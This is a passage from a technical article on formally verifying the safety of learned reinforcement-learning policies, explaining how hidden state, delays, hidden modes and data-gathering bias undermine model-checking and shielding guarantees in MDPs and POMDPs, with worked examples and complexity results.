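# When hidden state breaks formal guarantees about a learned policy's safety

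## What a safety guarantee from a Markov model says

A policy is a rule that picks an agent's next action from what the agent has observed. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns its policy by trial and error. The policy is usually a neural network, and inspecting the network's weights rarely shows whether it will drive a robot into a wall. Formal verification is one way to find out. Engineers write a mathematical model of the environment, put the policy into it, and compute the probability of a specified failure. The result is a theorem about the model. Whether it also holds for the robot depends on two assumptions that real environments often violate: that the model's state contains everything that affects what happens next, and that the policy receives that state.

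### States, policies and specifications

The usual model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe it with four components: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function T(s, a, s′), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. (Training needs the rewards, but verification can do without them.) The state is everything about the present that affects what happens next. This definition is demanding because it requires the Markov property, which means that, given the current state and action, the past adds nothing to the prediction of the next state. An action's outcome in an MDP can be random, but Kaelbling and colleagues write that there is "never any uncertainty about the agent's current state".

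Gross (2026) gives a toy MDP in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*. A patient starts in state 0. Treatment a0 leads to survival with probability 0.3 and otherwise to an intermediate state 1. Treatment a1 leads to state 1 with probability 0.4 and to death with probability 0.6. In state 1, the only available treatment leads to survival with probability 0.8 and otherwise to death. Once a policy fixes the treatment in each state, only chance determines what happens next, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain. Under a policy that starts with a0, the patient dies with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Under one that starts with a1, the probability of death is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68.

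To call either policy safe, someone has to say what safe means. A safety specification is a precise statement of what must not happen. In the strict form that Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, use, it forbids the bad event outright: the water in a tank should never fall below one litre. Where chance plays a part such absolute safety is often out of reach, and the specification then sets a maximum probability, usually with a time limit. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is a common notation for this:

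P≤0.01 [F≤20 fail]

F means "at some point in the future", the limit of 20 is in steps, and "fail" labels the bad states. The formula means that the probability of a failure within 20 steps is at most 1%.

The wording of a specification deserves as much care as the proof. A robot that never leaves its parking place satisfies a bound on collisions if nothing drives into it. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, therefore also uses the "until" operator. The formula P≥0.99 [¬collision U goal] requires that the robot reach its goal without colliding on the way, with probability at least 0.99. A reward that penalises collisions cannot enforce such a bound, because it only trades collisions off against progress.

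### How a model checker computes the probability

Model checking means computing from a formal model whether, or with what probability, a stated property holds. Storm, the open-source program that Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, introduce, is one of the standard tools. For a learned policy the work goes roughly as follows. Starting from the initial state, the tool queries the network for its action, adds every state to which that action can lead, and repeats this for each new state until none are left. The result is the Markov chain of the policy. The tool then works backwards from the failures. Write pₖ(s) for the probability of a failure within k steps from state s, and π(s) for the policy's action there. In a failure state pₖ(s) is 1 for every k. In any other state p₀(s) is 0, and

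pₖ(s) = Σ T(s, π(s), s′) · pₖ₋₁(s′), summed over all next states s′.

Twenty rounds of this calculation give p₂₀ for the initial state, and the specification holds if p₂₀ is at most 0.01. If there is no time limit, the tool solves a system of equations of the same form.

The calculation covers every run that the model allows. Simulation could estimate the same number from sampled runs, but a thousand runs will probably miss a failure that happens once in ten thousand. Gross trained a neural policy on a sepsis model that other researchers had built from about 17,000 patient records, with 717 states and 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. The calculation gave a death probability of 0.1249 under that policy, and applying the same method to the whole MDP showed that no policy could do better. Both results are exact for the model, up to small numerical error. They support much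 weaker conclusions about patients, partly because, as Gross notes, the states are clusters that lose clinical detail and the records reflect how hospitals treated sepsis between 2001 and 2012.

### What a shield does with the result

A model checker evaluates a finished policy, while a shield uses the same kind of calculation as the agent runs to block or replace actions that the model marks as too dangerous. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for a shield: before the agent, where it provides a list of permitted actions, or after the agent, where it corrects an action only if the action is unsafe. In both places, the shield has to look ahead. For example, a car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge, so the shield has to exclude every state from which braking would come too late.

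A rule based on probabilities needs a threshold. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows an action if some continuation after it stays safe for the next h steps with probability at least 1 − θ. If no action qualifies, it allows those within a small margin of the safest one. A shield without such a fallback can get stuck, allowing no action at all. The horizon h is finite because, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) explains, the probability of some violation over unlimited time is often one, and then every action looks equally bad.

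Such a shield doesn't account for the risk that the agent has already run, so many small permitted risks can add up to more than θ. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can keep every policy within a probability bound without also restricting some safe policies. In its example, the bound is 0.5 and chance sends the agent to one of two states. A policy that gambles in only one of them stays within the bound, but a policy that gambles in both is certain to fail. A shield follows a single run and has no information about what the policy would have done in the other state, so it must either block a gamble that is within the bound or allow a policy that gambles in both states. The paper also constructs shields that do keep the bound, but they block some safe policies. These problems arise even when the state is fully observable.

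### The guarantee is a conditional

The full guarantee is that if the model's transition probabilities match the world, and if at every step the policy receives the state that the model assigns, then the probability of failure within 20 steps is at most 0.01. For a shield, the second condition also applies to its own input.

Alshiekh and colleagues relax the first condition. They need only a rough abstraction of the environment, provided it is conservative, meaning that it allows every behaviour the real process can show, and possibly more. Heck and colleagues include the caveat that a shield makes an agent's decisions safe "within the assumed model". The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that writing down states and actions does not make an MDP correct. The state must contain the information needed to predict the future; otherwise the agent is solving a different problem.

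When a condition fails, the theorem remains true and its conclusion no longer follows. The real failure probability might still be below 0.01. Nobody has shown that it is. (Some guarantees do carry over to an agent that lacks part of the state, but they are weaker ones.)

### Observations and beliefs

A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, models an agent that cannot observe the full state. The state evolves as in an MDP, but the policy receives only observations of it. Kaelbling and colleagues write O(s′, a, o) for the probability of observation o when action a has led to state s′. For a robot with a camera and a neural network, this function is the perception model, which gives the probability of each possible output from the camera and network for each true state.

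Their running illustration is a robot in an office building, where a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. If its policy responds only to the latest observation, it will do the same thing in every place that looks the same. To do better it needs memory, and the theory identifies what the memory should hold. That is the belief: the probability distribution over states implied by the actions and observations so far. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new belief b′:

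b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b), with the sum over all old states s.

The sum predicts where the action has taken the system. Multiplying by O corrects the prediction using the observation, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues show this with four squares in a row, the third of which is a goal the robot can recognise. The robot starts out equally likely to be in square 1, 2 or 4. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise takes it west, and it does not see the goal. The probabilities for squares 1, 2 and 4 are now 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. If it tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, they become 0.1, 0.164 and 0.736, so the robot is probably at the eastern end, even though it has seen only blank squares.

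Both steps are necessary. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) report in *Belief-State Engine* that an earlier version of their algorithm left out the prediction step by mistake, an error that gives a wrong belief whenever the state can change.

A correctly computed belief contains everything from past actions and observations that helps with prediction, so it can serve as the state of a new MDP, though one with infinitely many states. The belief gives the true probabilities only if T and O are right.

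### Two doors and a tiger

In the standard small example, also in Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent faces two doors. A tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, and a reward is behind the other. The agent can open a door or listen, and listening identifies the tiger's side correctly with probability 0.85. Failure means opening the tiger's door.

Suppose the first growl comes from the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so only the correction step changes the belief. The probability that the tiger is on the left rises from 0.5 to 0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85. A second growl from the left raises it to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.97, while a second growl from the right would return it to 0.5.

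| What the agent has before it opens the better door | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| The tiger's true position | 0 |
| Nothing | 0.5 |
| One listen | 0.15 |
| Two listens that agree | about 0.030 |
| Three listens that agree | about 0.005 |

Suppose an engineer models the game as an MDP whose state is the tiger's position. For the policy "open the other door", the model checker returns a failure probability of exactly 0. The engineer then deploys the policy with a microphone that supplies the position, and it fails 15% of the time. The transition probabilities and the calculation were correct, but the proof assumed that the policy would observe the tiger's actual position, and the deployed policy received only the microphone's report of it.

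Memory helps, but a good policy can still miss a specification. With a reward of 10 for the right door and penalties of 100 for the tiger and 1 per listen, the best long-run rule Kaelbling and colleagues compute is to listen until one side leads by two growls. Its failure probability per opened door is the 0.030 in the table, three times what a 1% bound allows. Waiting for a lead of three would satisfy the bound, but no number of growls reduces the risk to the 0 in the original proof.

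### Where hidden state comes from

Hidden state is any part of the state that the policy does not observe directly or that the model used for the proof leaves out. The most familiar source is noisy or missing sensing, as in the tiger example.

Delay is another source of hidden state. If observations arrive three steps late, even a perfect sensor reports the state as it was three steps ago. *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) points out that treating the latest available observation as the state violates the Markov assumption, because what comes next also depends on actions whose effects have not yet been observed. An augmented state fixes this. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines it as the last observed state together with all the actions chosen since, which makes anything older redundant. The agent knows both parts, so the fix is complete in principle, but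 it can make the state space much larger. With 717 states, 25 actions and a delay of three steps, there are up to 717 × 25³, or about 11 million, augmented states.

Environment modes are conditions, such as darkness, that persist over many steps and change how the system behaves. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes the hidden-mode MDP, in which each of a few modes is its own MDP and the agent can only estimate the current mode from past observations. *Multi-Agent Informational Learning Processes* (2020) notes that every hidden-mode MDP has an equivalent POMDP.

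A hidden mode is easy to confuse with a wrong transition probability. Suppose a camera misreads one frame in ten, and a vehicle leaves the road after three misreadings in a row. If misreadings are independent, any three given frames are all misread with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. Now suppose it is dark a fifth of the time, and the camera misreads half the frames in the dark and none in the light. The average is still one in ten, but the probability of three misreadings in a row is 0.2 × 0.5³ = 0.025, which is 25 times as high. The first calculation would be wrong here because the model has no variable for light, so measuring the average more precisely would not correct it.

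When the state is known but the probabilities are uncertain, verification can use an interval MDP, which replaces each probability with a range. Volk and colleagues compare uncertain probabilities with hidden state in a children's game whose players must pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. With a fair die, the best achievable chance of winning is 0.6314. If each face's probability can vary between 5/36 and 7/36, that chance ranges from 0.4315 to 0.7961. To introduce hidden state, they add a player who secretly removes fruit before the start. A fully informed policy then wins with probability 0.66574, and the best policy that relies on observations wins with probability 0.65986, a difference of about 0.6 percentage points. Hidden state can therefore make little difference in one model and change a failure probability from 0 to 0.15 in another, so its effect has to be calculated for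 each model.

### History-dependent and partially observable

Some authors call these environments history-dependent and others call them partially observable, but they often mean the same thing. In the two-door game, a record of the growls alone does not have the Markov property, because the probability that the next growl comes from the left depends on growls before the latest one. It is 0.745 after one growl from the left and 0.829 after two. If the record also includes the tiger's position, earlier growls no longer matter. With the tiger on the left, each growl comes from the left with probability 0.85. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020) builds on this idea with a statistical test of whether older observations still carry information once the model's state includes the recent ones, and tries it on the same game with less accurate listening.

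Adding the missing variable to the state, where possible, restores the Markov property. For the sepsis tool, which handles only policies without memory, Gross suggests adding the relevant history to the state description and accepting a larger model. This repair works fully in the fruit game without the theft. Hiding the trees from the players does not change the chance of winning, because a policy can keep count of what it has picked.

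For a safety guarantee, though, the variable must be available to the policy as well as included in the model. If a delay is known and constant, the agent can store its own recent actions. If the variable is darkness, someone can fit a light sensor. Adding the tiger's position to the model makes the transition probabilities exact, but the agent in front of the doors still hears only the growls.

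## Which guarantees survive hidden state, and which do not

A bound on failures that covers every policy in an MDP still holds for an agent that receives only part of the state, provided the model is complete and includes the hidden variable. If the model leaves that variable out, even a bound over every policy can fail. A proof that one policy is safe when it receives the true state does not carry over to the same policy acting on an estimate.

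### Bounds over every policy

The calculation in the previous section followed a single policy. To bound all policies at once, a model checker takes the worst action at every step:

pₖ(s) = max over actions a of Σ T(s, a, s′) · pₖ₋₁(s′), summed over all next states s′.

As before, pₖ is 1 in a failure state, and p₀ is 0 everywhere else. If p₂₀ is 0.01 for the initial state, no policy fails within 20 steps with a higher probability. This bound holds whatever the policy observes. With k steps left in state s, the agent may choose its action using the full state, a blurred image or a memory of old observations, or it may choose at random. In every case, the probability of a failure is at most that of the worst action, which is pₖ(s).

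*Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (Bork, Junges and colleagues, 2020) uses the corresponding inequality for beliefs. The failure probability of any policy that relies on observations is at most the average, weighted by the belief, of the highest failure probability that a fully informed policy can cause from each state.

Such bounds are often too high to be useful. Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020), in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*, call the results "too pessimistic" and give the example of Mastermind, where one player has to guess a secret code. A player who can see the code wins at once, so a bound that covers such players gives little information about players who have to guess. Bork and colleagues give a nine-state example in which a policy with access to the state reaches a marked state with certainty. Policies that use only observations can reach it with probability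 0.65 but not 0.7, and the best of them without memory reaches it with probability about 0.57. If the marked state is a crash, the bound over every policy is 1, although no policy the agent could run reaches 0.7. In the two-door game the bound is also 1, because it covers a policy that uses the tiger's location to open the tiger's door.

These bounds are most useful where the available actions can do little harm in any state. Suppose a robot has a mechanical speed limiter that works regardless of software commands. If a correct model of the robot and limiter gives a failure probability of 0.01 for the worst policy, that bound still holds when the robot's lens is dirty.

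The same reasoning gives limits on how well a policy can do. In the sepsis model from the previous section, no policy that knows the patient's state brings the probability of death below 0.1249, so no policy that receives only part of that state can either.

### Proofs that need the true state

Many proofs establish only that some safe policy exists, or that a particular policy is safe when it receives the state. Neither result applies to a policy that acts on an estimate of the state. In the two-door game described earlier, the proven failure probability of 0 rose to 0.15 when the state was hidden.

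The gap can be much larger. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives an example with two states that look identical and two actions, A and B. A is the right action in one state and B in the other. The right action gives a reward of R and moves the system to the other state, while the wrong action gives −R and leaves the system where it is. The table sets R to 1 and discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step.

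| Policy | Discounted total payoff | Wrong actions in 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the state and acts on it | 10 | 0 |
| Alternates between A and B | 8 at worst | 0 or 1 |
| Tosses a coin at every step | 0 on average | 10 on average |
| Always takes the same action | −8 at best | 19 or 20 |

The last two policies are memoryless, meaning they respond only to the latest observation, which here is always the same. Their shortfall grows in proportion to R, which is why the literature says that memoryless policies can do "arbitrarily worse". A failure probability cannot exceed 1, but in this example it can go from 0 to 1. If a single wrong action counts as a failure, the informed policy never fails, while a policy that always takes the same action is certain to fail by the second step. Memory helps only partly, because the alternating policy still has to guess its first action and so fails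 half the time if both starting states are equally likely.

*Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs* (Cohen and Parmentier, 2022) traces a similar result to a maze example that Littman published in 1994. It also cites Littman's proof that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. *State-Free Deterministic Policies* (Kaelbling, 1996) describes a robot that leaves an office to find a printer and often ends up in one of two places that both look like a hall but require different actions. A robot that always takes the same action when it sees "hall" needs, on average, an infinite number of steps to reach the printer.

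How much memory an agent needs depends on the task. *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* (Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff, 2026) proves a lower bound on the loss of any controller with B bits of memory. The bound is the product of three quantities: how often the agent reaches beliefs that call for different actions, how much a wrong action there adds to the loss, and how much of the information needed to choose is missing from the memory and the current observation combined. If the agent never reaches such beliefs, the bound is zero.

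In Kutay and colleagues' main example, an agent has to name its position on a ring of K squares. At each step after the first, the sensor reports the position with probability q and otherwise reports only the latest movement. If no readings are lost, an agent with enough memory is never wrong. With B bits of memory, its probability of error at each step after the first is at least (1 − q)(1 − 2ᴮ/K), and Kutay and colleagues construct a controller that achieves this minimum when 2ᴮ divides K. For 16 squares, 3 bits and q = 0.2, the minimum is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and a fourth bit reduces it to 0.

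Like a policy that needs the true state, a shield computed for the true state depends on the agent perceiving that state correctly. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) consider a shield that allows an action only if the best continuation fails with probability at most λ. They prove that an agent behind this shield fails within n steps with probability at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is about 0.18 for λ = 0.01 and 20 steps. The theorem assumes that the agent starts in a safe state, never gets stuck and perceives the state perfectly. If perception is imperfect, the shield may look up the permitted actions for the wrong state, a case the theorem does not cover.

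For an agent with a camera, Scarbro and colleagues have the network output a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Their modified shield allows only actions permitted in every state in the set. They seek a much weaker guarantee than the theorem's, namely that after an allowed action there is very probably still a policy that would keep the agent safe if perception were perfect from then on. Even this would be straightforward to prove only if the calibration data had the same distribution as the situations the shielded agent meets. A new policy visits a different mix of states, so the data may not meet that condition.

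*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) applies a true-state shield to beliefs. The method adds up the probabilities of the states in which the original shield would allow an action, and permits the action only if the total is at least a threshold β. In the two-door game with β = 0.99, this rule would allow only listening until one side has three more growls than the other. Unlike the original shield, it needs the sensor's error rates. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) is also designed for an agent without the full state, but Scarbro and Mangal note that it does not account for how probable each observation is, which can make it too cautious to use.

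### When the model leaves the variable out

The argument for bounds over every policy relied on T(s, a, s′) being correct no matter how the agent reached s. A model fitted to observations can violate this condition.

Suppose a delivery robot turns left or right at a junction into one of two corridors that look identical. The left corridor is harmless and the right one ends in an open stairwell. In the recorded runs, the robot turned left 90% of the time. An engineer who treats "corridor" as a single state finds that driving on from it led to a fall in 10% of the runs, and enters 0.1 as the transition probability. Both turns lead to the same state in this model, so it bounds the probability of a fall at 0.1 for every policy, even though a new policy that always turns right would fall every time.

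The 0.1 describes the policy that gathered the data as much as it describes the corridor. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, express this as a weighted average. If several hidden states s share the observation x, the fitted probability of observing x′ next approaches

Σ ω(s, a) · Pr(x′ | s, a), summed over the hidden states s behind x.

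The weight ω(s, a) is the fraction of the agent's samples of action a at x that came from s. For the robot, the sum is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. With more data from the same policy, the estimate converges to 0.1, which is wrong for both corridors.

Starre and colleagues also show that the samples may not be independent, because the outcome of one visit can affect which hidden state the agent is in on the next. The usual accuracy guarantees for fitted models assume independent samples. The paper replaces them with an inequality that holds despite this dependence, so the estimate approaches the weighted average, although the weights still come from the runs that produced the data.

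Collecting new data with the improved policy does not solve this problem. Kaelbling describes a cycle in which an engineer gathers statistics under one policy and computes the best policy for them, but running that new policy changes the transition probabilities. Some learning algorithms that do not fit a model have the same problem. Q-learning, for example, estimates the long-run value of each action directly from experience. Singh and colleagues prove that with hidden state, its final estimates depend on the policy that gathered the experience. In an MDP they do not, as long as that policy keeps trying every action in every state.

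The error can also arise when the data-gathering policy had information that the model lacks. Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020), in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that visits a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly with equal probability. Hugging the teddy pays 1, hugging the grizzly pays −0.5, and running away pays 0. The model predicts the payoff from the actions alone. If the agent in the data could tell the bears apart and hugged 95% of the teddies but only 5% of the grizzlies, then among the recorded hugs

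Pr(grizzly | hug) = 0.5 × 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.05.

The model therefore predicts a payoff of 0.925 for visiting the forest and hugging whatever is there. The true payoff is 0.25, because half the bears are grizzlies. If staying at home has a payoff of 0.6, a planner that uses this model goes to the forest, where even the best policy gets only 0.5. The model also understates the probability of hugging a grizzly by a factor of ten.

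Choosing randomly between hugging and running while gathering data would correct this estimate, but Rezende and colleagues warn that random behaviour needs an enormous amount of data in complex environments. They instead give the model a variable that the agent computes between its internal state and its action. Engineers can record such a variable for an artificial agent, but not for the doctors or drivers whose decisions often make up the data. For the robot at the junction, turning randomly would change the estimate from 0.1 to 0.5, which is still wrong for a policy that always turns right, so that model has to record which way the robot turned.

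Leaving a variable out does no harm if the states it separates behave alike. Starre and colleagues explain that if all the states behind an observation have the same rewards and the same probabilities for the next observation, the merged model is an MDP and the worst-case results no longer apply. Small differences between merged states cause limited errors. Suppose the agent can observe failures, and the distributions of the next observation for any two merged states differ by at most δ, measured as the largest difference in the probability of any event. Each step can then add at most δ to the error, so a failure probability over 20 steps is wrong by at most 20δ. For the two corridors δ is 1, so the bound is 20, which is useless because a probability can't be wrong by more than 1.

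### Hidden conditions that persist

Even if the policy never changes, a fitted average may be correct for each step and still give the wrong probability for a whole run, because hidden conditions often last from one step to the next.

The camera in the previous section misread one frame in ten. The probability that it would misread three given frames was 0.001 if the errors were independent and 0.025 if they all occurred in the dark. The probability is 0.1 if the errors come from a condition, such as low sun, that is present in 10% of runs and makes the camera misread every frame in those runs. An engineer who knows only the error rate can still guarantee that this probability is at most 0.1, because three errors can't occur together more often than any one of them occurs. To guarantee a lower probability, the engineer needs evidence about how the errors are related.

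Persistence has a different effect when a single failure ends the run. Suppose 10% of runs are in a bad mode with a failure risk of 0.1 per step, and the other runs carry no risk. The average risk at the first step is 0.01. A model that omits the mode applies this risk independently at every step, which gives a failure probability of 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 0.18, over 20 steps.

| Calculation | Probability of failure within 20 steps |
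|---|---|
| Model without the mode | 0.18 |
| True average over all runs | 0.09 |
| Runs in the bad mode | 0.88 |
| Runs in the good mode | 0 |

The model overstates the average because it spreads the risk over all runs, while the failures are concentrated in a tenth of them and each run can fail only once. A certificate based on 0.18 would be correct for a fleet that operates in all conditions. But if night is the bad mode, the true figure for an operator who works only at night is almost five times as high.

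One remedy is to replace the single risk with a range. If the risk at each step can lie anywhere from 0 to 0.1, the worst-case risk over 20 steps is 0.88, and this bound holds in either mode. Scarbro and Mangal treat perception errors similarly, letting the error rates vary within their ranges at every step. This covers fixed but unknown rates as a special case and makes the shield more cautious. But the range must include the rate in every mode, and a confidence interval from pooled data may not include them all. With 10,000 independently sampled steps and a failure rate of 1%, a 95% interval runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%. This interval excludes both actual rates, 0 and 10%, and more data would narrow it further.

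The other remedy is to put the mode into the model. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) describes multiple-environment MDPs, a kind of hidden-mode MDP in which the mode, or environment, stays the same for the whole run. Like other hidden-mode MDPs, each has an equivalent POMDP. If the POMDP's probabilities are right, a bound over every policy holds again, and a model checker can report the risk in each mode separately. The policy may still need memory or randomness to do well. In the paper's example, the action that leads to the goal in one environment is wrong in the other, so the agent has to mix the two.

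### How often the worst cases occur

These theorems and examples show what can happen but not how often, and in experiments the results of memoryless policies vary a great deal from task to task. Loch and Singh (1998), in *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy*, stress that the negative results concern the worst case. They trained memoryless policies on four problems from the literature. In a grid world where the agent could observe only the eight neighbouring squares, the learned policy took a total of 416 steps to reach the goal from all 46 starting squares, compared with 404 for a policy that knew its position.

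In a smaller maze, where the agent could observe only whether there were walls to its left and right, Loch and Singh checked all 4,096 memoryless policies. The best earned a reward of 0.024 per step, compared with 0.1108 for an earlier policy with memory. A policy that also used one previous observation earned 0.1124. Cohen and Parmentier tested a public library of POMDPs and found that the best memoryless policy came within 20% of the optimum in 60% of the instances.

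That result is encouraging for performance but provides little evidence about safety. A policy within 20% of the best reward could still break a 1% limit on failures, and the research problems were not sampled from the environments in which people use robots. The benchmarks also cannot show how often engineers leave out a variable that matters, because each comes with a complete model of its environment.

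## Model checking with beliefs: what theory allows and what tools achieve

The previous section's bounds over all policies are often too high because they include policies that receive the full state. A bound that covers only policies that rely on observations would be tighter. Model checkers compute such bounds by tracking the agent's belief instead of the state. This works well for some models with tens of thousands of states and badly for others with a few hundred, and no algorithm can handle every model.

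### The belief MDP

Because an agent can compute its belief, beliefs can serve as the states of a fully observable MDP, called the belief MDP. When the agent takes action a in belief b, each possible observation o leads to one new belief. This happens with probability Pr(o | a, b), which is the denominator in Bayes' rule.

In the two-door game, the belief is the probability that the tiger is on the left. Listening at a belief of 0.5 moves it to 0.85 or 0.15 with equal probability. Listening again at 0.85 moves it to about 0.97 with probability 0.745 and back to 0.5 with probability 0.255. Opening the right-hand door at 0.85 ends the game, with a failure probability of 0.15.

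Bork and colleagues show that the highest failure probability in the belief MDP equals the highest that any observation-based policy can cause in the POMDP. Ordinary model checking would therefore be enough if the belief MDP were finite.

The belief MDP is usually infinite. In the two-door game, every lead that one side can build up gives a different belief, so a tool can compute the successors of any one belief but never runs out of new ones. Some models are exceptions, such as the fruit game with hidden trees. Volk and colleagues modeled it as a POMDP with 22,469 states and 546 observations, and Storm returned matching lower and upper bounds of 0.63135 on the chance of winning. Its belief MDP is simple because counting the picked fruit reveals the state.

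### What no algorithm can compute

Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 2003 that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether some policy eventually reaches a given set of states with a probability above a given threshold. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* that the highest probability can't be computed even approximately for every POMDP, because no algorithm can always distinguish values above 2/3 from values below 1/3. In a fully observable MDP, the highest probability can be computed in polynomial time.

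A tool can compute the highest probability of a crash within one step, two steps, three steps and so on. If some policy's crash probability exceeds the threshold, one of these values will eventually exceed it too, so the tool will find a dangerous policy given enough time. If all policies are safe, the search may go on forever without proving it.

The lowest achievable risk is easier to compute than the highest. Fijalkow and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Bertrand, Bouyer and others showing that an algorithm can approximate the best probability of staying safe forever in every POMDP. But if the specification also requires a robot to reach a goal, then again no algorithm can approximate the best achievable probability in every POMDP.

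A time limit removes the obstacle in principle, because the agent can then reach only finitely many beliefs. Deciding whether a policy can achieve a given total reward in a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete. A computer can do this with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. With two actions and two observations, the agent could reach as many as 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, beliefs after 20 steps.

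### Certainty and belief supports

Some questions without a time limit do have an algorithm, such as whether a policy can reach a goal with probability 1 while reaching a bad state with probability 0. To answer this question, a tool needs only the belief support, the set of states to which the belief gives non-zero probability. After an action and an observation, the new support contains every state that the action could lead to from a state in the old support and that could produce the observation. There are finitely many supports, so the tool can search a finite MDP whose states are supports.

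The number of supports can be exponential, since n states that look alike have 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets. The problem is EXPTIME-complete, so any algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) includes a grid world with 65 states and four observations that has 2.9 × 10¹⁷ supports.

They avoid listing the supports by using a SAT solver, a program that looks for values of yes-or-no variables that satisfy a set of logical constraints. The variables describe which action a policy takes for each observation and which states it can then reach. The constraints require that the policy can reach no bad state and that a path to the goal remains from every state it can reach, so any solution describes a correct policy.

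Such a policy has no memory, so the method adds memory through shortcuts. In one example, a maze has a top row of five cells, with a corridor leading south from each end and from the middle. The goal is at the bottom of the middle corridor, and the bottoms of the outer corridors are forbidden. The upper cells of all three corridors look the same, but a robot must go north in the outer corridors and south in the middle one, so no memoryless policy works from the outer corridors.

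The solver first finds a memoryless policy that works from the two ends of the top row by walking to the middle and then going south. It stores this policy as a single new action and searches again. From an outer corridor, the robot can now go north and then take the stored action. Each round adds only supports from which success is certain, but the method can miss others that would need more complex memory.

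Junges and colleagues tested 12 grid-world instances on a laptop, with limits of 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory.

| Method | Instances solved |
|---|---|
| Model checking on the MDP of supports | 3 of 12 |
| Earlier SAT method with two memory states and paths of up to 30 steps | 4 of 12 |
| SAT method with shortcuts | 12 of 12, in 2 to 753 seconds |

The longest of these runs was for a model with 816 states and 7.7 × 10²⁵ supports. The tasks differed between methods. Model checking finds every support from which success is certain, the earlier SAT method looks for one policy from the start, and the shortcut method ran until it could add no more supports to its set. Junges and colleagues report that this set was in practice complete on their benchmarks, but model checking could confirm that for only three within these limits.

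Supports do not depend on exact probabilities. If an engineer enters 0.1 for a transition whose true probability is 0.3, the result still holds, as long as the model has the right set of possible transitions and observations. But the method also cannot use a sensor reading that makes a state unlikely without ruling it out. In the two-door game, the support always contains both positions of the tiger, whether the microphone is wrong 15% of the time or once in a million. If a robot's camera network can give any output in any state, the supports are the same as without a camera, so the method can certify only behaviour that would be safe without one.

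### Models that allow more

In the two-door game, no policy opens the correct door with probability 1, but for any lower probability, some policy achieves it by waiting for a larger lead. No algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether policies can get arbitrarily close to probability 1. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing POMDPs*, compare the general case with POMDPs in which every state the system enters has some chance of being announced to the agent.

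| Question about reaching a target, without a time limit | Any POMDP | Revealing POMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Can a policy reach it with probability 1? | Exponential time | Exponential time |
| Can policies get arbitrarily close to 1? | Undecidable | Exponential time |
| What is the highest probability, approximately? | Undecidable | Exponential time |

An announcement resets the belief to a single state, so uncertainty cannot accumulate forever. The idea comes from *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024), which applies it to richer specifications, such as "from some point on, the alarm never sounds again". For these, supports alone can give a wrong answer. The paper's counterexample has two states and an agent that learns nothing. The system almost surely ends up in the second state, but the support always contains both because it does not reflect how unlikely the first has become.

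Belly and colleagues conjecture that such revelations are common in practice, for example in systems that occasionally reset in a way the agent can observe, but they leave the question to future work. The announcement must reveal the entire state. A satellite fix that gives a robot its position is not enough if the robot still does not know whether its brakes are worn. Under their weaker definition, which requires only that the agent can work out the state again and again, revelations can take a very long time. Belly and colleagues construct models with n + 2 states in which no revelation can occur for at least 2ⁿ − 1 steps, which is more than a million steps for 22 states.

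Fijalkow and colleagues found another class in which an algorithm can approximate the highest probability to any precision. They require that the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. Once an agent learns the state, it therefore never loses track of it. The class includes the two-door game, if opening a door ends the game, and models with an unknown mode that stays fixed for the whole run. It excludes a robot whose wheels can slip without affecting its observations. The algorithm takes triply exponential time, so it is not yet a practical tool.

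### Why discounting is a poor escape

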